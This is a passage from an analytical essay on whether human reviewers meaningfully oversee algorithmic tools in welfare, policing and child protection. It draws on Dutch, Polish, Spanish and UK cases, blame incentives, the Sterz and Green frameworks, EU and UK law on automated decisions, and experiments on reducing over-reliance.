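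Clerks reportedly changed well under 1% of profiles, but that figure is unconfirmed, and it can't show whether review was a formality unless we also know how often the profiles were wrong. The evidence against the tool is stronger than in Spain. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the Algorithms Misleading?*, found that it failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their own assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. If the formula put a fifth of people in the wrong profile, for example, clerks who changed 1% of profiles would have corrected at most one error in 20.

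Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues also found that the designers had wrongly conceptualised the main variable, so it isn't clear what a correct profile would have been. A clerk might see that a man needed a training course, but no amount of time would have let her check a measurement whose meaning nobody had properly worked out.

Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights organisation, brought much of this to light by collecting statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewing officials and unemployed people. It called for a right to appeal against the profile. Without one, an unemployed person with the wrong profile depended on the clerk to notice and change it.

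### Dutch reviewers who never saw the score

Between April 2013 and November 2019, the Dutch tax authorities used a risk model to choose which claims for childcare and rent benefits their staff should check by hand. The finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), describes how the model worked. Each month, before payment, it scored new and changed claims from 0 to 1 for the risk of errors. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff received as many of the highest-scoring claims as they could handle.

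The reviewers did not know the score or why they had received a file. They checked the claim against the legal requirements. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, they could phone the claimant, ask for documents or invite the person to a service counter if something looked wrong.

Hiding the score prevents reviewers from deferring to it. But much of the problem with the model was whom it selected. It used whether a claimant had Dutch citizenship as a factor, which the data protection authority later judged unlawful and discriminatory. A reviewer who saw one file at a time, without being told why it was selected, couldn't have noticed the pattern.

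She also couldn't undo the effects of selection by clearing the claim. The ministry says new claimants sometimes waited several months for their first payment, while existing claimants kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a more severe effect, an immediate suspension of benefits.

The review itself could also harm families. Staff wrongly reduced benefits when claimants did not send a document or the office failed to record it properly. The rules were so strict that the authorities could reclaim everything a family had received over a missing signature on a childcare contract. A reviewer could apply the rules exactly and still ruin a family over a trivial mistake. Her finding then went back into the model as an example of an incorrect claim, which could make similar families more likely to be checked.

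This feedback could also reduce the bias. According to the ministry, the citizenship indicator lost influence as the model received more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality, and the authorities removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. If the ministry is right, the reviewers helped to correct a bias they didn't know about, though the correction took five years.

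The model recommended only that someone check a claim, so an override rate makes little sense for it. A better measure would be the share of selected claims that were correct, compared with the share among randomly chosen claims, which staff also checked. The ministry says its evaluations at the time covered the model's technical performance, the handling of files and the proceeds. It later admitted that it had not thought enough about the model's purpose or its results as a whole.

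People outside the tax authorities had doubts from the beginning. In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman questioned the citizenship indicator and, after hearing the authorities' explanation, concluded that the rules were not discriminatory by design but could be in practice. The wider scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, became public in 2018. The data protection authority published its findings in July 2020, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Amnesty International emphasises that harsh laws and the authorities' refusal to explain their decisions also contributed, so better review of the model's selections would not have prevented the whole scandal.

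### Time and targets

A heavy caseload can force a reviewer to approve files without reading them. Suppose she has 420 minutes a day to finish 42 files. She needs 30 minutes to read a file properly and 2 minutes to approve one unread. She can read 12 files (360 minutes) and has to approve the other 30 unread (60 minutes), but her manager will see 42 completed reviews. If she picks the 12 at random and catches every error in them, she will correct only 29% of the tool's errors on average.

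There is weak evidence from Spain that overwork makes human review more of a formality. Eticas cites work by Estévez Mendoza suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic ratings when the pandemic increased their workload. According to a summary of the audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raise fewer ratings when they feel overworked, but the audit's sample of victims and lawyers was not representative. Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because a report to the Spanish police takes at least a couple of hours, according to AlgorithmWatch. The Dutch authorities also adjusted the number of selected files to the staff available.

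The authorities automatically gave a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", to parents they had already labelled as fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000. This second label stopped the parents from repaying in instalments, and nobody checked whether it was justified. According to Amnesty International, the authorities used the threshold only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

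Targets can also affect which mistakes an agency cares about. The Dutch tax authorities had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the costs of their detection methods, including the risk model. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive, since wrongly reclaimed money also counted towards the target, while clearing an innocent family took up staff time and brought in nothing. The target applied to the organisation, so it is less clear how much pressure individual reviewers felt.

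Monitoring also discourages overrides if managers review only the overrides, as workers in Allegheny believed theirs did. Suppose a caseworker overrides the tool in 20 of 1,000 cases and is right in 16 of them, while 60 of the recommendations she accepts are wrong. A manager who reviews only the overrides will find the 4 bad ones and none of the 60 errors the caseworker accepted. The caseworker may conclude that overriding less is safer, although most of her overrides were right.

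### What an override can cost the worker

Unequal blame can make a caseworker follow a tool even when she thinks it is wrong. Suppose that if someone comes to harm after she overrides the tool, the blame costs her 10 (in lost reputation, say, or a disciplinary hearing). If the same harm follows a decision to accept the tool's advice, it costs her only 2, because she can point to the score. Let p be the probability that the tool is wrong, and assume that harm follows whenever she makes the wrong choice. Overriding then has an expected cost to her of 10(1 − p), and following the tool costs 2p. Overriding is better for her only if

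10(1 − p) < 2p

which means that p has to be above 10/12, or 83%. If the blame were equal, she would override whenever p was above 50%.

| Cost to her of harm after overriding | Cost to her of harm after following | How sure she must be that the tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |

This can let many errors through. Suppose she suspects the tool is wrong in 100 files. She is 60% sure in 40 of them, 70% sure in 30, 80% sure in 20 and 90% sure in 10. If her confidence is calibrated, the tool is wrong in 70 of these files. With equal blame for either error, she overrides it in all 100, and 30 decisions end up wrong. If the blame is 10 for a wrong override and 2 for wrongly accepting the tool's output, she overrides it only in the last 10 files, and 62 decisions end up wrong, 32 more because of the unequal blame.

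Extra paperwork makes this worse. If an override also requires an amount of effort k, she has to be more than (10 + k)/12 sure the tool is wrong. That threshold is 92% when k is 1 and 100% when k is 2, at which point she never overrides the tool, even if she is certain it is wrong. A slightly annoying form can therefore stop overrides entirely if workers already have reason to fear them.

The example assumes that both mistakes do the same harm, but often they don't. An agency may reasonably want more certainty before a worker closes a high-risk report than before she investigates a low-risk one. But that standard should depend on the harm to the family, not on whether the worker can point to a score.

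The numbers are invented, and there is little direct evidence on how agencies distribute blame. Allegheny workers' comments about overrides suggest that the pressure is real but don't show how strong it is.

The argument also doesn't explain the Spanish figures well. Officers there can only raise a rating, so at worst an override wastes their colleagues' time. An officer who fears blame for a woman's death should raise many ratings, yet officers seem to have raised only about 5%. Perhaps they felt that a low rating fully protected them from blame, or they agreed with the rating.

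### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes another problem with blame in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly protect the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it, by taking the moral and legal blame when a system they hardly controlled goes wrong. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which public attention centred on the operators' errors.

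A caseworker could easily be held responsible for a decision she had little chance to review. Suppose an agency gives her a score with no explanation and ten minutes per file, and records her as the decision-maker. If a child dies after she accepts a low score, the agency can truthfully say that a professional made the decision. It may then discipline or retrain her without changing the tool or the workload, so the next caseworker is likely to make the same mistake.

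This seems to conflict with the blame calculation, in which following the tool protects her. If the agency blames her as much for wrongly following the tool as for wrongly overriding it, both penalties are 10, and she should override it whenever she is more than 50% sure that it is wrong. Being in a moral crumple zone is unfair to the worker, but it wouldn't by itself make her defer to the tool. But a reviewer who can't see how the tool reached its answer may never be 50% sure that it is wrong. She will then follow it however large the penalties are, and more blame would only punish her for lacking information.

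The European cases don't clearly bear out Elish's prediction. In the Netherlands, ministers took much of the political blame, and the scandal brought down the cabinet. In Spain, Eticas found it unclear who is responsible for the level of protection a woman receives, so an officer may reasonably expect little blame for leaving the rating unchanged.

### Britain's test of a model that picks claims to review

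In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model that identifies Universal Credit claims for review, according to *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Universal Credit is the country's main working-age benefit. In a Targeted Case Review, the department checks whether a claimant is getting the right amount, and may find an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*). Millions of claimants will go through one in the coming years, according to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026).

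The department says staff will make all the decisions. It gave a similar assurance about its earlier anti-fraud technology, telling the Big Issue that "a member of staff will always make the final decision" about fraud or error. In October 2026 it told parliament that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That statement is compatible with the test, because the model can select a claim for an accuracy check and the person doing the check can then suspect fraud.

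There is a good argument for using such a model to choose which claims to review, since the department can't review them all at once. Suppose it wants to find 400 incorrect claims. If 20% of claims chosen at random are incorrect, it would have to review 2,000, of which 1,600 were correct. If 40% of the claims a model selects are incorrect, it would have to review only 1,000, of which 600 were correct, so 1,000 fewer people would go through a needless review.

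Critics are concerned about bias, transparency and the stress on claimants. Their best reply to the promise that staff make the decisions is that a review can harm claimants before anyone decides. Jamie Thunder of the charity Z2K told the Big Issue that any suspension of benefits can be devastating, whether a person or an AI system imposes it, and that some last for months. *Risky business*, Stevens's article for the Child Poverty Action Group, describes claimants who went without benefits for months after a person or a system flagged them as a high fraud risk. Even if a caseworker eventually clears the claim, the claimant may already have missed months of rent.

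A model could also select the same people repeatedly, since many of the facts that raise a claimant's score may not change from year to year. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a woman describes how repeated reviews harmed her, even though the department knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Her account shows the harm that repeated reviews can do however the department chooses claims, but it isn't evidence about the new model.

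The Dutch reviewers also had the final say, but this did not protect families from unfair selection. The comparison is limited, though, because the British model is still in testing and the Dutch rules were unusually harsh.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has been less open about its record than its critics want. It introduced a machine-learning model for requests for Universal Credit advances in 2021 and was still using it in April 2026 (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The chair of parliament's Public Accounts Committee used the case to urge departments to be transparent about such tools. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into concerns that the processing of these requests discriminated against some nationalities. It sought assurances from the department and took no further action, but that decision doesn't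 establish that the model is fair (IMA, 2026, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*).

The October question to parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of these referrals the department had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as race and disability. The department gave no figures because it said it makes no such direct referrals. It could publish the same figures for the claims its new model selects and for claims chosen at random. These would show whether the model identifies incorrect claims better than chance and which groups go through the most needless reviews. A caseworker can't see either from a single file.

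## What does a meaningful review require, in principle and in law?

A review is meaningful if the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. Spanish police couldn't lower a rating, Polish clerks didn't know the rules behind a profile, and Dutch tax staff didn't know why the software had picked a claim, so each group lacked at least one of these. Reviewers also need feedback on their past decisions to get better at reviewing.

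### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs some information from outside the tool, or she can check only whether the output sounds plausible. Allegheny's screeners had the call and the original records, but a caseworker who reads only a summary has nothing to compare it with.

The reviewer also has to understand the work and the tool. The Allegheny supervisor who was wrong about public assistance records may have known a great deal about families but not enough about the tool. A data analyst who understood the model but had never dealt with a neglected child would have the opposite problem. Reviewers who lack either kind of knowledge may replace right answers with wrong ones, which is worse than no review.

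A reviewer who is short of time can use less of her knowledge, and may even lose the power to act. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of an override option available only for a split second. The equivalent in casework would be a deadline after which the software's default takes effect.

Her authority has to be real as well. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no difference, such as a broken stop button, "pseudo-options", and distinguish them from real options that are unattractive. Allegheny's override was real but unattractive. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025*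 (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for the EU's own institutions.

Having no real choice also affects how people see their role. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw an AI system and a drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than those who had one.

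A reviewer may have all of this and not use it because she fears blame, doesn't care, or even wants the wrong outcome. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist official who overrides a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers can make the job more motivating but may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions. Making a reviewer account for her decisions may lead her to read more carefully, but if she has to file a report after each override, she may let a wrong output stand because she can't explain what is wrong with it.

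Feedback matters over the course of many reviews. A screener could review a single report well on her first day without it, but if nobody learns how the cases turned out, neither she nor the agency can tell whether her overrides fix errors or add them.

### Are these conditions enough?

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, define effective oversight more formally. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

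| Condition | What it means for a screener |
|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what happens to the report |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the family, the tool and her options |
| Self-control | She can choose a course of action and carry it out |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent harm, with due regard for everyone affected |

Competence consists of knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the table already covers, so it is not a separate condition. In their account, time pressure, exhaustion and automation bias weaken one or more of the four conditions.

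Sterz and colleagues think the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. An agency that denied a screener the information or the power to correct an error therefore can't fairly blame her for missing it. This makes Elish's complaint about moral crumple zones more precise.

It's hard to find a reviewer who meets all four conditions and still fails, partly because of how Sterz and colleagues define them. They define epistemic access as "sufficient" knowledge, meaning enough for the reviewer to achieve her objectives. Suppose a screener reads the whole file, understands the tool, and still closes a report on a child in danger because she gives too much weight to good school attendance. Sterz and colleagues can reply that she didn't know enough. They could say the same after any mistake, so an agency can't use the definition to determine in advance whether its reviewers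 will catch errors. They defend the vagueness as deliberate, since different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power, and they leave open how much is enough.

An agency can more easily check whether a reviewer has the file, relevant training, half an hour and permission to disagree, but these are not sufficient for a meaningful review. The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment had the images and years of practice, and were free to reject the advice, but still got most cases wrong when the advice was wrong.

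Part of the explanation may be that small failures multiply. To correct an error, a reviewer has to look at the evidence that would expose it, recognise the error, and then act. If the chances of these are l, r and a (each given that the previous step succeeded), the share of errors she corrects is

d = l·r·a

Suppose a caseworker looks at the right evidence in 60% of the cases where the tool is wrong, recognises the error in 70% of those cases, and overrides the tool in half of the cases where she recognises it. She corrects 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%, of the errors. Even if the agency got her to act on every error she recognised, she would correct only 42%.

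This also leaves out the right answers she changes to wrong ones. So the conditions can help an agency work out why a review fails, but it has to measure decisions to know whether the review works.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them depend on oversight that people mostly can't provide.

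Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't affect most of the controversial tools, because a person already makes the final decision. An agency can also avoid these restrictions by adding someone who approves every output. Letting officials keep the discretion to override outputs doesn't solve the problem either, because people are bad at judging which ones to override.

Under the documents that call for meaningful input, reviewers should be able to disagree with the tool, understand it, and avoid depending on it. Green replies that most officials can already disagree and tend to make decisions worse when they do, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. He also cites Bainbridge's point about asking people to supervise a system that is supposed to outperform them.

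Green also objects that oversight rules make flawed tools seem acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular. If the score never changes a sentence, judges have no reason to use it, and if it does, the court should have decided whether it was good enough to do so.

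He also thinks these rules let agencies take credit for a tool while avoiding blame. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it just a "second opinion" when people criticised it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he estimated that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

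Green proposes that before an agency adopts a tool, it should have to show in writing that the use should not be banned outright and that the tool suits the decision. He does not want to remove the reviewer and let the algorithm decide. The table shows how he thinks the human's role should depend on the decision and the tool.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
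|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | People mostly or entirely decide, with the tool's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy tool | The tool mostly or entirely decides | People mostly or entirely decide, with the tool's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the tool, the agency would also have to test whether they can oversee it, first in experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then review the evidence and approve or reject the tool. Green models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

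Hotline screening surely belongs in the right-hand column, since every family's circumstances differ and the goals conflict. A county could therefore use a risk score only if the score was trustworthy and research had shown that screeners make better decisions with it.

### The case for discretion

The best reply to Green is that a reviewer can improve a tool's decisions even if she is less accurate than the tool on average. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a screener working alone would be right in 750. In 30 of the 100 cases the tool gets wrong, she knows a decisive fact that the tool lacks, such as that the father whose record raised the score is in jail and has no contact with the child. She gets 930 decisions right if she overrides the tool only in those 30 cases, but only 750 if she overrides it whenever she disagrees.

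This is roughly what De-Arteaga and colleagues think happened in Allegheny, where screeners investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low. Green acknowledges that the staff there overrode many errors, but notes that algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse in other research. How well reviewers correct errors depends largely on what they know, so an experiment in which people see only the facts the algorithm used can't show what a screener who has heard the call would do.

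Newer evidence also supports the defenders of discretion. In Grimon and Mills's trial, children came to less harm when teams had a score they were free to ignore. The trial compared teams with and without the tool, so it is better evidence that people can use a score well than that they reliably catch its mistakes.

Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has clarified what makes it effective. They cite research showing that, for some tasks, people choose more accurately when a tool limits them to a set of answers that very probably includes the right one than when they choose freely. Because the gain comes from restricting people's discretion, it supports careful design more than it supports discretion.

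Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms therefore seems too strong for child protection, at least where workers have their own sources of information. His argument about the burden of proof is stronger. If a county tells families that its screeners protect them from the tool's errors, it should have evidence that they do.

Collecting that evidence would take a lot of work. Suppose a county wants to show that its screeners correct more than half of the tool's errors. If they correct 30 of 50 errors in a test, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. If they correct 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%, all of it above half. But if the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, it takes about 2,000 ordinary files to find 200 errors, or 1,000 hours of work at 30 minutes a file. The county could save time by choosing files with known errors, though people often disagree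 about what the right decision was in a child protection case.

Waiting for proof also does harm if the tool would have helped, and nobody required unaided screeners to pass a similar test. A randomised trial like Colorado's gives better evidence than a laboratory experiment, but under Green's proposal a county would need encouraging laboratory results before it could start such a trial.

Even perfect reviewers wouldn't answer all of Green's objections, because some tools are unjust no matter how accurate they are. A parent may object to the county using her old jail records to predict whether it will take her child. If that objection is sound, better reviewers wouldn't resolve it, and they may make the tool harder to oppose.

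### The EU's token-gesture test

European law limited automated decisions as early as 1978, when France barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). Today the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

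A decision still falls under this rule if the person reviewing it approves everything. In guidelines quoted by Green, the EU's data protection authorities said that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant information. Otherwise, the decision counts as solely automated, though it may still be lawful because a government can pass a law to authorise it.

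The distinction also affects what a family can find out. An organisation that makes solely automated decisions must disclose this and provide meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. An agency may avoid these duties if its review counts as meaningful, so it has a reason to overstate what its reviewers do.

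Green notes that EU authorities and Britain's regulator have warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the tool too often. This test has the same weakness as any override rate, and an agency could pass it by overriding a few files at random.

### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. According to Rijo, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Credit bureaus therefore can't assume that Article 22 concerns only the lender. By analogy, the ruling could matter to a company or central office that scores families for a local agency, even though a caseworker makes the final decision.

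The phrase does not specify a percentage. Allegheny's screeners investigated most of the reports that qualified for the high-risk label, but also about half of the others. A lawyer could use these rates to argue either that the county drew strongly on the score or that screeners often decided against it. To decide between these arguments, a court would need to know what screeners would have decided without the score, which is hard to establish in a lawsuit, as it is in a study.

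The EDPS is more cautious. It says that if staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the agency should presume "automation by default", and so treat the system as if it were deciding alone and set up effective oversight. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS stresses that its paper does not interpret the law, so an agency that ignores this advice isn't breaking a rule.

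Regulators can more easily punish companies that use no reviewer at all. The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. It has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated, so the case doesn't show how much review would have been enough. Uber has appealed.

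### Automation bias in the AI Act

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the circumstances, reviewers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must give reviewers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

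Sterz and colleagues find it odd that Article 14 singles out automation bias when other biases, exhaustion and low motivation can also undermine a review. They add that the article doesn't mention understanding a system's inputs. This is a serious gap for casework, since bad inputs caused the errors that Allegheny's screeners seem to have caught. The research on training that Green cites also suggests that a reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still have it.

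The EU amended the Act in 2026, and these rules will now apply to high-risk uses such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't name child protection screening, so it is less clear whether a hotline's risk score would count.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mostly gave the EU more time. The delay at least lets agencies test their reviewers, but nobody has yet settled how effective a review has to be. Sterz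 and colleagues expect courts will have to decide.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain has moved away from the EU's approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law from 5 February 2026, and a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. An organisation that makes significant decisions automatically must tell people about those decisions, let people respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention.

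Britain's regulator, the ICO, explains the new test in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft it published in March. A reviewer should assess the decision while she can still influence the outcome, and she should have the authority to change it. She should be trained well enough to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and she should consider the data and factors behind the decision. She has to do this for every decision about a person, not just a sample. The organisation should record what she did.

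In one of the ICO's examples, an HR manager's review counts as meaningful if he checks an employee's attendance data before issuing a warning prompted by the clocking-in system. This is fairly easy to do, because a list of late arrivals is simple to understand. The ICO warns that reviewers may find it harder to explain or challenge a decision that relies on profiling, which includes most risk scores.

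The draft doesn't list time as a separate requirement, though a reviewer without enough time could hardly meet the others. It also focuses on the data behind the decision, but a screener could study everything that went into a score and never learn about the treatment a child had received in another county. The EU authorities' call to consider all relevant information is better on this point.

The ICO was consulting on its draft guidance on automated decisions and plans to base a statutory code on it, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, the ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Its draft impact assessment (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO's review of recruitment found that employers described tools as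 "decision-support" when there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

The more permissive British rules may not help child protection agencies much, because tighter restrictions apply when a significant automated decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, and their files contain a lot of it. An agency whose human review is only a formality would probably have to show that a law requires or authorises the decision and that the decision meets a condition of substantial public interest.

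### A new screener, a score of 19 and ten minutes

Suppose a screener in her second month takes a call from a school. A nine-year-old boy has arrived without lunch three times in two weeks and seems tired. The tool gives a score of 19, and she has ten minutes before the next call. Nobody has told her what goes into the score. She has time to read two of the 12 earlier reports in the family's file, and they mention the mother's drinking. She can recommend closing the report, but a supervisor would have to approve. She recommends an investigation, and the supervisor accepts after a glance at the score.

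If she had read the other ten reports, she would have learned that the boy's father made nine of them during a custody dispute, and that investigators found nothing each time. She might still have recommended a visit because of the drinking, but she would have had a reason to doubt the score of 19.

EU and British law do not apply to an American county, so the table shows how the case would probably turn out under each test if the hotline were in Europe.

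| Test | What matters most | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues | She has read little of the file and doesn't know what the score reflects | Not effective |
| Green | Whether the agency has shown that new screeners decide better with the tool in ten minutes | Without such evidence, the agency shouldn't use it this way |
| GDPR, token gesture | Whether she or the supervisor really weighed the evidence | Probably a token review |
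| GDPR, SCHUFA | How strongly decisions at the hotline depend on the score | One case can't settle it |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Whether the agency gave her training, authority and support | Probably a breach, if the Act covers the tool |
| ICO's draft guidance | Her training and whether she considered the relevant data | Probably no meaningful involvement |

A court might not consider the screener's review a token gesture, because the screener talked to the teacher and read two reports rather than just approving a number. The agency could also argue that an investigation isn't a significant decision because it only gathers information. That argument seems weak, since an investigator who questions a boy and his mother at home can affect their lives a great deal, but if a court accepted it, Article 22 wouldn't apply.

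The supervisor could have made the review meaningful, because she had the authority to close the report and presumably the experience to recognise a custody dispute. If she had spent 20 minutes on the file, it would hardly matter that the new screener had only ten minutes. One reviewer who knows that nobody else will read the file provides more protection than two who each assume the other has read it.

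Ten minutes can also be enough. If the teacher had described fresh burns on the boy's arms, the screener would have sent an investigator whatever the score, and reading about the custody dispute wouldn't have changed her mind. Her training, authority and deadline would have been the same. So an agency can't show that its reviews are meaningful just by describing its procedure, and the ICO is right to apply its criteria to each decision.

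## Which remedies reduce over-reliance?

Several remedies make people less likely to follow a tool's wrong advice, but most also make them less likely to follow its correct advice. The most promising remedy is to have workers record their own judgement before they see the tool's output, but experiments on it have had conflicting results, and none involved caseworkers deciding real reports.

The accuracy formula shows when such a trade is worth making. As before, e is the share of cases the tool gets wrong, d the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of right answers that they spoil. If a remedy raises d by Δd and f by Δf, accuracy changes by e·Δd − (1 − e)·Δf, so the remedy helps only if

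e > Δf / (Δd + Δf)

Suppose a new procedure leads workers to correct another 20% of the tool's errors but also to wrongly override another 5% of its right answers. The procedure makes decisions more accurate only if the tool is wrong more than 20% of the time. An agency whose tool is wrong less often than that should not use the procedure, unless the errors it corrects are much worse than the ones it adds.

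### Judging before seeing the output

A worker who has written down an answer first can compare it with the tool's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Two thirds of them got AI advice on 12 classroom scenarios, half of it wrong, and had to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The wrong advice was to assume the student was disengaged and to call on students at random.

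When the advice was wrong, trainees who judged first gave the right answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was right, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. By these figures, judging first improves overall accuracy if the tool is wrong in more than about 6% of cases. But given the margin of error, judging first could lower accuracy by as much as roughly 12 points when the advice is right, which would put the threshold above 40%. It is therefore unclear from this experiment whether judging first helps with a tool that errs in one case out of ten.

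*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a more discouraging result from online volunteers. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated the probability that a defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. In one of the three cases, a supposed AI system contradicted the statements. Among the 74 people who judged first, 66% were right about this case before they saw the system's assessment, but only 43% afterwards. That was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the assessment first. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, also showed no lasting benefit from judging first.

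Of the 74, only ten ended up agreeing with the system's wrong answer, while 32 settled on "medium". The advice seems to have made them less confident without persuading them. Yan's trainees had no middle option and had to commit to a reason, which may be why they kept their first judgements more often. Neither experiment shows whether judging first helps people who doubt themselves in particular, though one might expect such people to retreat to the middle.

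The time needed to record a provisional recommendation before seeing a tool's output depends on the tool. An Allegheny screener usually runs the score late, so this step would take her a minute, and the agency would also learn what she would have decided without the score. A caseworker using a tool that summarizes case files would have to read the whole file first, which would use up most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

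### Forcing people to reflect

Recording a first judgement is one kind of "cognitive forcing", a step that interrupts a quick reaction to make someone think. Doctors and pilots used such steps, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs, long before AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI. They asked 199 online workers to pick the ingredient in a meal that contained the most carbohydrate, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

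With these forcing steps, people followed wrong suggestions 48% of the time instead of 64%. But their overall accuracy hardly changed (57% against 56%), so they must have done somewhat worse when the suggestion was right. The table shows these results beside Yan's.

| Procedure | Right when the advice was wrong | Right when the advice was right | Tool error rate above which the remedy helps |
|---|---|---|---|
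| Yan: advice first | 37% | 66% | |
| Yan: judgement first | 54% | 65% | 6% |
| Buçinca and colleagues: advice at once | 8% | 72% | |
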